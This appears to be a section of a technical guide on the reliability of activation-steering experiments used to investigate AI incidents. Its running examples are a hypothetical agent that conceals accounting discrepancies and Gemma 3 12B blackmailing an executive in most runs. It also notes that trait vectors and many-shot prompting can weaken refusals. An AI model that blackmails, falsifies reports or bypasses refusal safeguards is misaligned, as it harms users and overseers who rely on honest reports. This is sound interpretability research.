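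General damage should have a similar effect whether the investigators add or subtract the vector. The effect of a direction that the later layers respond to should reverse. To separate the two, investigators can convert the failure rates to log-odds, write L(α) for the result, and split the change at each dose into an odd part and an even part:

odd = [L(α) − L(−α)] / 2,  even = [L(α) + L(−α)] / 2 − L(0)

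In the invented table at α = 2, the odd part is 1.15 and the even part is 0.01, so nearly all of the effect reverses with the sign. In Zolfaghari's sweep of Llama, the rate of incorrect answers rose by similar amounts at −1 and +1. The odd part there is 0.06 and the even part is 1.2, which looks like damage to the model.

The test needs a baseline failure rate that can detectably rise or fall. If a failure occurs in 1 percent of unsteered runs, a few hundred runs are unlikely to be enough to detect a decrease.

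Sign reversal gives no evidence about what a vector represents. To first order, flipping the sign of any vector that isn't exactly perpendicular to the gradient reverses its effect, even if the vector represents an unrelated concept. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports this for vectors representing traits such as openness. Vectors that made models more likely to give harmful help when added made them less likely to do so when subtracted, and vice versa, with approximately symmetric effects.

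### Harmless vectors and harmful behavior

Li and colleagues built vectors for nine traits, none explicitly about refusing requests. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and counted unsafe answers to harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. When the prompts had no jailbreak wording, steering typically changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. The average change across all traits and doses was 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. In one illustration in the paper, a "self-awareness" vector alone raised the rate in Qwen 14B from 4 to 42 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

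Investigators can use these shifts as a rough baseline. If a vector for openness can move a harmful behavior by several points, the rise in false reports from 6 to 9 percent at α = 1 in the invented table is no evidence that the concealment vector is special. The rise to 52 percent at α = 4 is much larger than those shifts.

Li and colleagues don't compare their vectors with random directions, so some of the shift may be general disruption. The sign reversal is evidence against disruption as the main explanation, and so is the vectors' relationship to the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The more a trait vector pointed along the refusal direction, the more it reduced unsafe answers, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.96 across the six models. But subtracting each vector's component along the refusal direction reduced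 the average shift by only 6 to 25 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects much more broadly, across 67 behaviors in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each behavior they could steer reliably, they swept the coefficient over a range in which the text stayed coherent, and a judge scored every output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. They also cite several earlier studies in which steering toward harmless goals weakened safety behaviors, including *The Rogue Scalpel* by Korznikov and colleagues (2025).

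Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. A random direction moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient, but that check covered six combinations and one random seed.

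These figures help estimate how surprising a rising curve should be. If side effects are as likely to raise a behavior as to lower it, a vector for an unrelated behavior has about a one in five chance of measurably raising any given behavior. A difference-in-means vector computed from the failures themselves should have a higher chance, estimated at 50 percent in the earlier table of evidence ratios.

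A single pattern, in which the model becomes more expansive or more terse, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the side effects. A concealment vector that mainly made the bookkeeping agent terse could raise the rate of false reports because short reports leave out the discrepancy. Investigators can check for this by steering with a brevity vector and measuring report length at each dose.

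Comparing directions geometrically can't replace these measurements. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with a refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, which conflicts with Li and colleagues' result. The two teams used different models and prompts, and Ong and colleagues mostly tested ordinary or borderline requests, where refusal may depend on other things. Ong and colleagues also found that between 18 and 26 percent of pairs with significant effects both ways had effects of opposite sign. In one model, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results.

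Kwon's experiment has the same problem on a smaller scale. The acknowledgment vector also suppressed feedback that users had explicitly requested, from 77 to 7 percent of replies in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 percent in the other. This suggests that in the Qwen models the vector acts much like a general switch for feedback. Kwon argues that it still represents what the user wants, because its cosine with a direction for giving feedback is only 0.09 to 0.13. The low cosine is weaker evidence than the drop in requested feedback, because nearly perpendicular vectors can have identical effects on behavior, as the sixteen-investigator example showed.

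### Blackmail in Gemma 3 12B

In July 2026, a researcher applied several of these comparisons to blackmail by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, in the scenario Anthropic used with Claude. Given the same prompt each time, Gemma blackmailed the executive in about two thirds of runs and wrote only honest emails in the rest.

The researcher recorded activations from 83 verified blackmail runs and a matched set of runs without blackmail, then trained a classifier at each of the model's 48 layers. When the model first noticed its leverage, the classifiers couldn't predict whether it would blackmail. By the end of its written reasoning, they could, with an AUROC of about 0.74. The researcher used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "decision" direction.

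Subtracting this direction at first seemed to suppress blackmail, but a random vector of equal length suppressed it just as much. The researcher then swept three layers, having specified in advance which would count as the real test. The blackmail rate fell from 67 percent to between 53 and 60 percent, a change within the noise. The direction was associated with the decision, but steering along it had no detectable effect. With 15 runs per condition, though, a single comparison would miss even a true drop from 67 to 33 percent about half the time.

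The researcher also removed the decision direction from the activations at every layer. Blackmail fell to zero, but only because all fifteen runs produced the same few junk tokens, repeated until they reached the length limit. Removing random directions instead also broke the model in three of five attempts. A random direction normally carries only one or two percent of an activation's length, so removing it should have had almost no effect. The procedure itself seems to damage this model, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether Gemma uses the decision direction.

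The researcher built a "desperate versus calm" vector from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing the same situation with different emotions, and added it at layer 16. Positive coefficients push toward desperation.

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 73% |
| −1 | 13% | 100% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| +1 | 80% | 80% |
| +2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions at magnitude 2 | 0% | 0% |

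The percentages match 15 runs per condition, which would mean 2 cases of blackmail at −1, 10 at zero and 12 at +1. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.008 for the drop at −1 and p ≈ 0.7 for the rise at +1. This is fairly good evidence that calm steering reduced blackmail, but weak evidence that desperate steering increased it. The rise is also uncertain because three runs at +1 were incoherent, and the rate could have been anywhere from 80 to 100 percent if they had stayed coherent.

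The researcher regards the comparison at magnitude 2 as the best evidence that the effect is specific. The calm push left 73 percent of outputs coherent and eliminated blackmail, while every random push of the same size made the text incoherent. This shows that Gemma tolerates the calm push better than a random one, but not how a random push affects blackmail while the model still writes sensibly, because incoherent text can't be used to blackmail anyone. The desperate push at +2 damaged the text nearly as much as the random ones.

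The researcher ran no random directions at magnitude 1, where steering toward calm cut blackmail to 13 percent with every output coherent. The researcher acknowledges this gap, which matters because a random vector had already lowered the blackmail rate in the test of the decision direction. Filling it would take about 20 random directions at magnitude 1, and vectors for unrelated emotions would be a harder test. The range of usable magnitudes is probably narrow for any vector. Ong and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B stayed coherent only up to pushes of 2 to 10 percent of the activation norm, compared with 30 to 80 percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

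The desperation and decision directions have a cosine of about 0.75, but only the desperation direction had a clear effect. If the two vectors were equally long and acted at the same layer, the first-order account would give the decision direction three quarters of the desperation direction's slope, plus the contribution of its remaining component. For the total to be zero, that component would have to reduce blackmail slightly more per unit length than the desperation direction increases it. A simpler explanation is that the researcher steered with the decision direction at a less sensitive layer or less strongly. The researcher can't rule this out, and is about 80 percent confident that the emotional steering effect is real but only about 50 percent confident that the emotional content is responsible.

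### What a specific effect establishes

Suppose the concealment vector has a larger effect on false reports than each of 20 random directions, the shuffled-label vectors and several vectors for unrelated concepts. Suppose also that the effect reverses when the vector's sign is flipped, and that the agent's other behaviors barely change. The investigators can then claim that steering with the vector raises false reports because of its particular direction, at the doses and on the invoices they tested. This is a stronger form of the influence claim, and it is worth establishing because the evidence did not support it for either the Qwen function vector or Kwon's support direction.

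The Llama function vector outscored all four alternatives, but its score depended on its length. It was 26 times as long as the typical difference between Llama's activations on scrambled and correct prompts. When Shih and colleagues shortened it to that length, its score fell from 0.824 to 0.017. Replacing the activation at the same layer with one from a correct prompt scored −0.015, and the typical difference between activations, stretched to the function vector's full length, scored no higher than 0.085. Llama translates well when the examples are correct, but evidently not by changing its activation at this layer and token the way the function vector does.

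A vector can have a large and specific effect on a behavior that the model normally produces through a different mechanism. Comparison directions can't detect this, because testing them also means steering the model. Passing all of these tests therefore doesn't settle the use and origin claims.

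## How reliably steering vectors work across prompts and settings

A steering vector can pass every comparison test on average and still have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on the prompt an investigator cares about. The bookkeeping agent made its false report on one set of invoices, but the sweep averaged over many. The more the effect of steering varies between prompts, the less reliably that average predicts the effect on those invoices. Tan and colleagues measured this variation example by example and found it to be large.

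### The steerability score is a dose-response slope

Tan and colleagues measured how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the steered trait over the other option. Their measure is the logit difference

m = logit(option with the trait) − logit(option without it)

If the model chooses only between these two options, m is the log-odds of the trait. The bookkeeping agent's sweep was nearly a straight line on this scale. A single pass through the model gives m exactly, so a change in m on one question has no sampling noise.

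The steerability score is the slope of the least-squares line through the average m at the seven multipliers λ from −1.5 to 1.5. Because the multipliers are symmetric around zero and their squares sum to 7, the slope simplifies to

s = { 0.5[m(0.5) − m(−0.5)] + [m(1) − m(−1)] + 1.5[m(1.5) − m(−1.5)] } / 7

A score of 1 means that each unit of the vector adds 1 to the trait's log-odds, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7. At small doses, the score is the product v·∇m from the first-order account. The formula uses only differences between opposite multipliers, so the score is zero for a U-shaped curve, in which steering either way makes the trait more common. The formula is also linear in m, so a dataset's score is exactly the average of its prompts' scores.

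### Prompts that respond in the wrong direction

Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of their 40 datasets consist of questions that a language model wrote to test for one trait, such as willingness to accept new goals. They built each vector from 40 percent of a dataset, used 10 percent to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half.

For every trait, the score varied widely between prompts, and some prompts had negative scores. Tan and colleagues call these prompts anti-steerable because adding the vector makes the trait less likely. In several datasets, almost half the prompts were anti-steerable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They counted a prompt as anti-steerable if the vector at λ = 1 lowered m. About a third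 of all prompts were anti-steerable, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3 to 50 percent.

If a vector has no average effect and the slopes scatter evenly around zero, half of them will be negative, however small they are, so a share near 50 percent does not mean that the vector has two strong and opposite effects. The figures for traits that steer well are more worrying. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis that extends the same experiments, reports that 9.5 to 22.5 percent of prompts moved the wrong way in the six most steerable datasets, depending on how Braun built the vector. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, these shares imply a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.3 times the average effect.

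Some of the variation comes from features of the prompt that have nothing to do with the trait. Tan and colleagues shuffled whether A or B stood for the trait, but the model was still easier to steer toward B in one dataset and toward A in another. It was also usually easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No". Shuffling removes the letter from the average vector, but the later layers can still respond to the vector differently when the answer is A.

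The vector can fail more completely if researchers don't shuffle which letter stands for which answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions in which A always meant that an action was taboo, B that it was normal and C that it was expected. They then gave the letters new meanings without changing the vectors. With the original meanings, steering shifted the model's preference by 4.63 log-likelihood units toward the intended answer. In one of the new arrangements, it shifted the preference by 3.00 units toward the originally correct letter and by 0.33 units away from the intended meaning.

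A bookkeeping agent's concealment vector could have a similar flaw, even though the agent doesn't choose between letters. If the vector mainly makes the agent more likely to say yes, the agent will give more false reports when the operator asks whether the accounts balance and fewer when the operator asks whether there are any discrepancies. Running the sweep with both questions would expose this.

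Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They added a sentence to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as a statement that the model believes nobody is watching it. Across datasets, the scores with and without the added sentence had a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Traits that steer well therefore tend to keep steering well when the prompt changes, though scores were lower on average. Vectors also carried over somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback for incident work, which focuses on prompts where the model behaved unusually.

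### When the average rises and many prompts fall

Suppose the investigators' invoices are of two kinds. On 60 percent of them, steering raises the rate of false reports from 10 to 50 percent as α goes from 0 to 4. On the other 40 percent, it lowers the rate from 10 percent to zero. If the log-odds change at a constant rate within each group, the sweep gives these rates:

| Coefficient α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
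|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of prompts | 10% | 16% | 25% | 37% | 50% |
| 40% of prompts | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| All prompts | 10% | 12% | 16% | 22% | 30% |

The bottom row rises smoothly and would pass the trend test, although no individual prompt follows that pattern. The average slope in log-odds is almost zero, at 0.01 per unit, because the gains in the larger group cancel the steeper losses in the smaller one. A researcher would conclude that the vector does nothing if they reported only the steerability score, and that it triples the failures if they reported only the failure rate.

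If the invoices from the night of the incident belong to the 40 percent, moving the agent further along the direction makes a false report on them less likely. The pooled curve would then support a false claim about the incident. Showing that the direction contributed to a particular failure therefore requires the curve for the prompt that produced it. Measuring that curve doesn't take many runs. By the usual power calculation, about 17 runs per dose would detect a rise from 10 to 50 percent on one prompt, and about 71 would detect a fall from 10 percent to zero. Ten runs on each of twenty prompts are too few to sort the prompts into groups, because a prompt with a constant 10 percent failure rate will often show no failures at one dose and two at another.

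Effects of opposite sign also occur in published sweeps. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge, in their written reasoning, cues contained in their prompts. In the smaller models, steering increased acknowledgment of some cues and decreased it for others, so the pooled effect was near zero. In Gemma 3 12B, the effects were mostly positive, with a pooled gain of 0.07.

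### Why one direction can fit a behavior badly

Braun's thesis looks for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vector. For each question, Braun subtracted the activation with the non-matching answer from the activation with the matching one, then measured the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. Datasets with higher average cosine similarity had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

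The lengths of the vectors give a rough idea of the cosines, because when individual differences point in different directions, much of their length cancels in the average. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset are equally long, this ratio is one divided by the average cosine, which would be about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

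Braun's second predictor is the discriminability index d′. It is the gap between the two groups' average projections onto the steering vector, divided by their typical standard deviation. A high d′ means the groups barely overlap along the vector. Higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

Braun concludes from these results that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. Adding αv shifts every activation by the same vector. If moving from honesty to dishonesty requires different shifts on different prompts, no single vector can produce them all, and their average will be wrong for many prompts. Tan and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that some traits correspond to several separate behaviors inside the model.

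The correlations fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Cancellation makes the vectors for traits that steer poorly shorter, so the same multiplier gives them a smaller dose. This could explain some of their small effects, but not why some prompts move the wrong way, since to first order a vector's length doesn't affect the sign of its effect. The cosines may also be low simply because Braun recorded activations on the answer token itself, so half the differences contain "A minus B" and the other half "B minus A".

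In Braun's comparison of prompts, adding an instruction to show or avoid the trait made the activation differences agree far more closely, because every pair then contained the same contrast in instructions. However, the resulting vectors steered no better. Agreement predicts which traits will steer well, but raising it by changing the examples doesn't seem to make steering more reliable.

The thesis also shows that in some datasets, the groups overlap along the steering vector but separate completely along a direction fitted by a classifier. This is weak evidence that the model represents the trait and the average fails to capture it, because Braun fitted the classifier to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and checked it on the same ones. With so many coordinates, a classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

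Investigators can compute the average cosine before they run a sweep, but they should compare each difference with a vector built from other pairs. Otherwise even unrelated differences will look aligned, because each one is part of the vector it is compared with. With n unrelated differences of equal length, the average cosine is about 1/√n. For 20 pairs that is 0.22, close to the value for Braun's least steerable traits.

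### How the vector was made

The choice of examples and token positions used to build a steering vector can matter more than any later step. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and changed only the activations used to build the vectors. The target behaviors included mentioning a given object, writing in a given style and refusing requests. They evaluated each vector at its best layer and strength, and counted an output as a success if it showed the target behavior and was still readable.

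Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior succeeded 47.6 percent of the time on average, while vectors averaged over all the tokens of text that already showed the behavior succeeded 19.8 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues think that activations are useful when the model is about to produce the behavior, and that activations recorded afterward mostly reflect what it has written. The result agrees with Luikham's finding that deception vectors from the end of the prompt steered better than vectors from the response, and it supports the bookkeeping investigators' decision to record activations just before the report begins.

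Ye and colleagues also improved steering by subtracting, for each prompt, the activation for the same final question without the instruction and examples that called for the behavior. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors built with this matched subtraction succeeded 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.1 percent for vectors built from ordinary contrasting examples and 28.8 percent for vectors averaged without any subtraction.

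Very different vectors can also steer equally well on average. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions in seven formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. The cosines between the formats' vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly steered better than the rest. According to the thesis, the effects of some formats were negatively correlated on individual questions. Two investigators could therefore build concealment vectors that are equally effective on average and disagree about whether steering makes a false report more likely on the incident's invoices.

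Sample size is a smaller problem, provided there are enough failures to collect. Averages of 5 to 30 differences varied widely in Braun and colleagues' tests, whereas averages of 200 to 500 agreed with one another almost perfectly. If the differences are equally long and have an average cosine c with the true mean, the vector from n of them has a cosine with it of about

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

For c = 0.25, this gives a cosine of 0.63 with 10 differences and 0.95 with 150. For c = 0.5, the cosines are 0.88 and 0.99. Braun found similar values, above 0.95 at 150 samples for most datasets. An agent that fails in 6 percent of runs needs about 2,500 runs to produce 150 failures. A vector computed from the dozen failures found in a first investigation is likely to be mostly noise.

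### What a flat sweep rules out

A flat dose-response curve is good evidence that adding this vector at this layer and these doses does not change the average failure rate by more than the confidence interval allows. It is weaker evidence that the model has no direction behind the behavior, because any of the choices above could have produced a bad vector.

A flat curve may come from steering at the wrong layer, but investigators who have searched the layers can mostly set that explanation aside. *Where to Steer* (2026) chose a layer separately for each input and got better results than with a fixed layer, in both multiple-choice tests and open-ended answers. But when Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search for the traits that steered worst, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a search that takes less compute. For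 most of the behaviors it tested, the layers with the highest d′ were at or near the best layer for steering.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts the prompts on which steering failed to produce the target word. On 30 to 90 percent of them, depending on the type of task, the activation had a negative projection on the steering vector. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept on those prompts. A simpler reading is that these prompts start further from the target, so the same dose falls short. Trying a larger dose would test this. On another 10 to 27 percent, small disturbances of any kind had large effects, and steering hardly worked.

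A flat sweep is much more informative if the investigators also test a vector that should work and measure the slope for each prompt. To get such a vector, they could tell the agent to make false reports, build a vector from those runs in the same way, and steer with it on the same invoices. If that vector raises the failure rate and the concealment vector doesn't, the layer and doses are probably adequate. If nearly all the prompt slopes are close to zero, the direction probably has little influence on these invoices. If the slopes are large but cancel out, the direction has a large influence, and the average is the wrong way to measure it.

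### Do multiple-choice results carry over to open-ended behavior?

Most of the evidence that steering vectors are unreliable comes from questions with two options, and it may not apply to an agent writing a report. Biases toward answering A or B can't arise where there are no lettered options. Gao and colleagues found that a component with only 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length carried 96.3 percent of its effect on the letters, so much of what a multiple-choice test measures may be specific to its format. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token before the answer, while most sweeps of harmful behavior steer every token the model writes.

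Some open-ended results support the reply. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used steering to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of model-written summaries, although strong steering caused repetition and invented facts. When *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) used GPT-4 to rate free-form answers, the difference-in-means vector outperformed the other tested methods on most datasets, as it had in multiple choice. Both results are averages, however, so even the best method could still push a third of the prompts the wrong way.

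Other results suggest that vectors become less dependable outside the multiple-choice format. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that personality vectors that worked on questionnaires had little visible effect on open-ended prompts, perhaps because the situation in the prompt outweighed them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tuned vectors for writing traits in one setting and applied them to summaries and emails. Several traits weakened considerably, but a tweet-like style became stronger. Bas and Novak's sweep of fifty behaviors was entirely open-ended, and the peaks still differed greatly between behaviors.

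Gao and colleagues report that testing the same vectors with multiple-choice questions and with written responses can lead to different conclusions about a behavior. They steered two Llama 2 chat models with published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, and had three language models judge 918 written responses to open-ended prompts. Raj also found that vectors chosen on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to free-form answers.

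A multiple-choice sweep therefore can't replace a sweep of the agent's actual reports. It is still useful for screening, because investigators can use the logit difference from a single pass per dose to find the prompts that move the wrong way. They can then focus their runs on those prompts and the ones from the incident.

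## What large coefficients do to the model's internal state

Whatever the prompts, the larger coefficients in a sweep put the model into internal states that ordinary text rarely, if ever, produces. In the invented bookkeeping example, α = 4 places the activation ten standard deviations from its usual position along the concealment direction. If the agent then makes more false reports, the direction may be responsible, or the later layers may be failing on an input unlike any they processed in training. Competition between possible outputs can make a failure rate rise and fall even without abnormal states, so investigators can't detect those states from the shape of the curve and have to check the activations.

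### Leaving the region that ordinary inputs occupy

According to the activation manifold hypothesis, a model's activations on ordinary inputs lie on or near a thin, possibly curved surface (a manifold) inside the much larger activation space. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that, for inputs the model handles stably, the activation falls within a small distance of this surface with high probability. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that Llama's activations vary along few dimensions, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show whether the surface is curved.

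A straight push can leave the surface in three ways. It can go past the surface's edge, which for the bookkeeping agent means beyond the largest projection in any unsteered run. Part of the steering vector can point away from the surface, as the noise in a vector built from few examples probably does. And if the surface bends, a straight push leaves it even when it starts out parallel. On a circle of radius R, a short push of length s along the tangent ends about s²/(2R) from the circle, so doubling the dose roughly quadruples that distance.

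Steering can also produce combinations of projections that almost never occur naturally, even when each projection stays within its natural range. Suppose the projection on the concealment direction has a correlation of 0.9 with the projection on a direction for urgency. A push of two standard deviations along the concealment direction leaves the urgency projection unchanged, although it would normally have risen by 1.8 standard deviations. Given the urgency value, the concealment value is now 2/√(1 − 0.81), or about 4.6, conditional standard deviations from its expected value.

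### The validity-decay model

Xu and colleagues use distance from the manifold to explain why stronger steering first increases an effect and then damages the output. They steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B toward psychopathy, power seeking and a set of concepts from the benchmark AxBench, using steering vectors and small changes to the weights. For each prompt they took two matched answers, one showing the concept and one its opposite. They computed preference log-odds from the relative probabilities of these two answers, and utility log-odds from the probability of producing either answer versus anything else.

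Their second assumption is that the later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold. They call this reliability validity and model its average at coefficient α as

D(α) = [1 + (α − α₊)²/L]^(−p)

where α₊ is the coefficient at which the straight path meets the manifold again, L sets how quickly validity falls, and p sets how steeply it keeps falling at large distances. Negative coefficients have their own three values. The two log-odds are then

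preference = (kα + b) D(α) + c
utility = u D(α) + w

where k measures how well the vector lines up with the model's preference, and b, c, u and w are constants. Utility has no kα term because Xu and colleagues assume that a vector for a concept is nearly perpendicular to any direction that represents general competence. While D stays close to 1, preference is a straight line in α, as in the first-order account. With α₊ = 0 and p = 1, the steering term kα/(1 + α²/L) peaks at α = √L, where half the validity is gone.

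The curves fit very well. For difference-in-means vectors, R², the share of the variation the formula accounts for, averaged 0.97 to 0.98 for both quantities in both models. Most of the other fits were above 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, and Xu and colleagues describe their form for D as a convenient choice. Far from α₊, the steering term scales as α^(1−2p), so it keeps rising if p is below one half, levels off at one half, and falls above it. One formula can therefore fit all three rising shapes in the earlier table of evidence ratios. The fit also uses only answer probabilities, not measured distances between activations and the manifold. It is good evidence that the formula summarizes sweeps well, but only weak evidence that distance from the manifold causes the damage.

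The utility measure counts only the two reference answers as successes, so a steered model loses utility when it writes a fluent, sensible third answer.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space. A shift that wasn't chosen to land on one of those points will miss them all with probability 1.

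Mishra and colleagues prove this for random vectors and for difference-in-means vectors built from at least two prompts per group. Someone could still compute a vector that moves one prompt's activation exactly onto another's, but the two runs would almost surely diverge at the next token. The proofs assume that the model uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, that its initial weights came from a continuous random distribution, and that its training took a finite number of steps. They don't cover quantization, which rounds the numbers inside a model. They also concern only exact equality, and the paper leaves the question of how close steered activations come to natural ones for later work.

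The theorem applies equally at α = 0.001 and α = 8, but a model pushed by a thousandth of the gap between the two groups will behave almost exactly as it did before. The theorem therefore doesn't show which rows of a sweep to trust. It does rule out treating a steered run as a replay of something text alone could have caused, and the bookkeeping agent received only text on the night of its false report.

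Mishra and colleagues steered three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with a refusal vector and an "evil" persona vector, on ten prompts each. An algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but on steered activations it found no match even for the first token. The nearest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, and running that prompt gave the ordinary unsteered response.

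They also tried to reach the steered states by prompting. They put up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before a new harmful request, a known way to get around refusals. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Steering and prompting against refusal thus produced similar behavior through different internal states. Even a clean sweep along the refusal direction would not have explained how the prompt worked.

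### Dormant pathways

A large steering coefficient may cause a failure by activating part of the network that plays no role in the model's ordinary failures. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a part dormant and show how an intervention can activate it. They studied patching along a direction, which replaces an activation's component along that direction with the value from another run.

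Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third. Patching the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, as if the patch had overwritten the network's record of its input, but the third unit still holds 1. The extra 4 comes from the second unit, which normally contributes nothing.

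Steering can activate a dormant unit more directly, because any push with a component along that unit can activate it. A difference-in-means vector offers some protection, since in this network it would have no component along the second unit, which is zero in every run. The protection weakens at large doses. Suppose one neuron in a later layer of the bookkeeping agent responds to the concealment direction only when the projection is more than 15 units above its normal average, and unsteered runs never go more than 10 units above it. With the earlier conversions, α = 2 is a push of 10 units and α = 4 is a push of 20. The neuron stays inactive in nearly every run at α = 2 and activates in nearly every run at α = 4. If it promotes false reports, those reports will become much more frequent, even though the neuron never contributed to one in an unsteered run.

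Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to predict "Mary". They searched for a direction that carried the order of the two names in the MLP at layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately). Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while patching the MLP's entire activation increased it by 8 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, patching along the remainder cut the preference by only 13.5 percent.

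Almost all of their examples come from inside MLP layers, where the output weights in GPT-2 Small ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions. They argue that the residual stream, where most steering takes place, is less prone to the illusion, and a direction they found there passed further tests. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about steering sweeps, but it doesn't show that any particular sweep has this fault. A similar discrepancy appeared in Shih and colleagues' Llama experiment, where a function vector restored translation but copying in the whole activation from a correct prompt at the same layer did not.

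Keeping an intervention small doesn't prevent it from activating a dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along a direction can do so even though it is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations.

### Disturbed attention

Steering can also change which parts of the prompt the model uses. An attention head multiplies a query vector from the current token by a key vector from each earlier token to get a score, then converts the scores into shares of attention that sum to 1. If a researcher adds αr to the query, the ratio between the shares of tokens i and j is multiplied by

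exp( α r·(kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d′ )

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the two keys and d′ is the length of the query vector. Attention moves unless r has the same product with every key.

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how steering changes the distribution of attention across tokens. On mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following tasks with contexts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens receive 80 percent of the attention. Steering the queries often moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and the shift grew steadily with the coefficient.

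Suppose one attention head gives 80 percent of its attention to the invoice lines that show a discrepancy, and steering raises the attention score of every other token by the same amount relative to those lines. An increase of 1 cuts the lines' share to 60 percent, an increase of 2 to 35 percent, and an increase of 4 to 7 percent. At a high enough coefficient, the agent would report balanced accounts because it had lost track of the mismatched lines. The judge would count this as a false report, so the failure rate would rise with the coefficient even though the agent's computation didn't involve concealment. Investigators can test for this by asking the steered agent to list the mismatched invoices. If it can list them but still reports balanced accounts, lost attention is a poor explanation.

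Rerouted attention can also contribute to the steering effect. When the researchers projected out directions that account for as little as 20 percent of the variation in the keys, general ability recovered but most of the steering effect disappeared. Removing only the components that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones kept over 95 percent of the steering effect and reduced the loss of general ability by a factor of 5 to 7. For the behaviors they steered, most of the effect evidently didn't depend on the harmful rerouting. However, they steered only the queries, where a single term captures the whole change, while a push to the residual stream also alters keys, values and MLP outputs.

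### Steering that follows the manifold

Some researchers steer along a path that stays close to natural activations instead of in a straight line. The clearest case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) is the days of the week. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?", its average activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop.

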